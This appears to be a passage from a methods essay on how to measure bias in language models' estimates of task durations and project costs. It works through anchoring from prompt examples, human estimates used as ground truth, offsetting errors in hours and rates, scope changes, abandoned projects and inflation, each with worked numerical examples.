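Most people who ask for a duration want to know how long a job will take a person, and the agents' errors about themselves are weak evidence of how well models estimate that. *BRIDGE* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how many minutes experts would need for various tasks. The prompts included example durations covering the expected range of difficulty. Such examples may improve the estimates, but they could also hide a bias by showing the model what a sensible answer looks like. A study of feedback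 training should ask the questions both with and without the examples.

Estimated human times are a poor substitute for measured ones. In *FrontierFinance*, a professional's initial estimates for the tasks ranged from 8 to 16 hours and averaged 12.5, while the analysts took between 6.5 and 35 hours and averaged 18. A model's correct prediction of the 18-hour average would look 44% too high if researchers scored it against the estimated average.

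### What a project will cost

None of the studies discussed here compares a model's estimates of project, software or budget costs with actual spending, so they don't show whether any bias in cost estimates is upward or downward. Lorenz and Fritz did look at ransom payments, but they compared model estimates with experts' estimates. The investment forecasts that fell after fine-tuning were about whether companies planned to spend more or less, not how much a project would cost.

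Evidence about time estimates isn't enough to judge cost estimates, because labor cost is hours times the hourly rate, and errors in the two can offset each other. If a model's hours are 30% too low and its rates are 20% too high, its labor cost is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of the true figure, or 16% too low. Materials and fees add further errors. A study should ask for hours, rates and the total separately, because feedback could change a total price that customers dislike without changing the hours, which they never compare.

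The final bill may also include changes made after the estimate. Suppose a model estimates $30,000 for a kitchen, and the client then chooses a more expensive worktop and adds a second sink, raising the bill to $36,000. The log ratio is −0.18, although the model may have priced the original kitchen correctly. Researchers can remove the cost of later changes from the bill, or give the model a description of the kitchen as built. They shouldn't include the approved budget in the main prompt, since the model could copy it.

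Records of finished projects leave out abandoned ones, and rising costs are a common reason to abandon a project. Suppose 90 of 100 similar software projects cost $100,000 each, and clients cancelled the other ten, which would have cost $200,000 each. The right average estimate before work began was $110,000, but a model that gave this figure for every project would look 10% too high against the finished ones. Inflation can cause the opposite error. If prices have risen by 4% a year and a model relies on prices from three years ago, its estimates will be about 11% too low even if it is otherwise accurate.

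These problems make accuracy harder to measure than the training shift. If a base model and its tuned version estimate the cost of the same kitchen from the same description, later additions and cancelled projects can't affect the difference between their estimates. Old prices also drop out of the comparison if both versions rely on prices from the same year.
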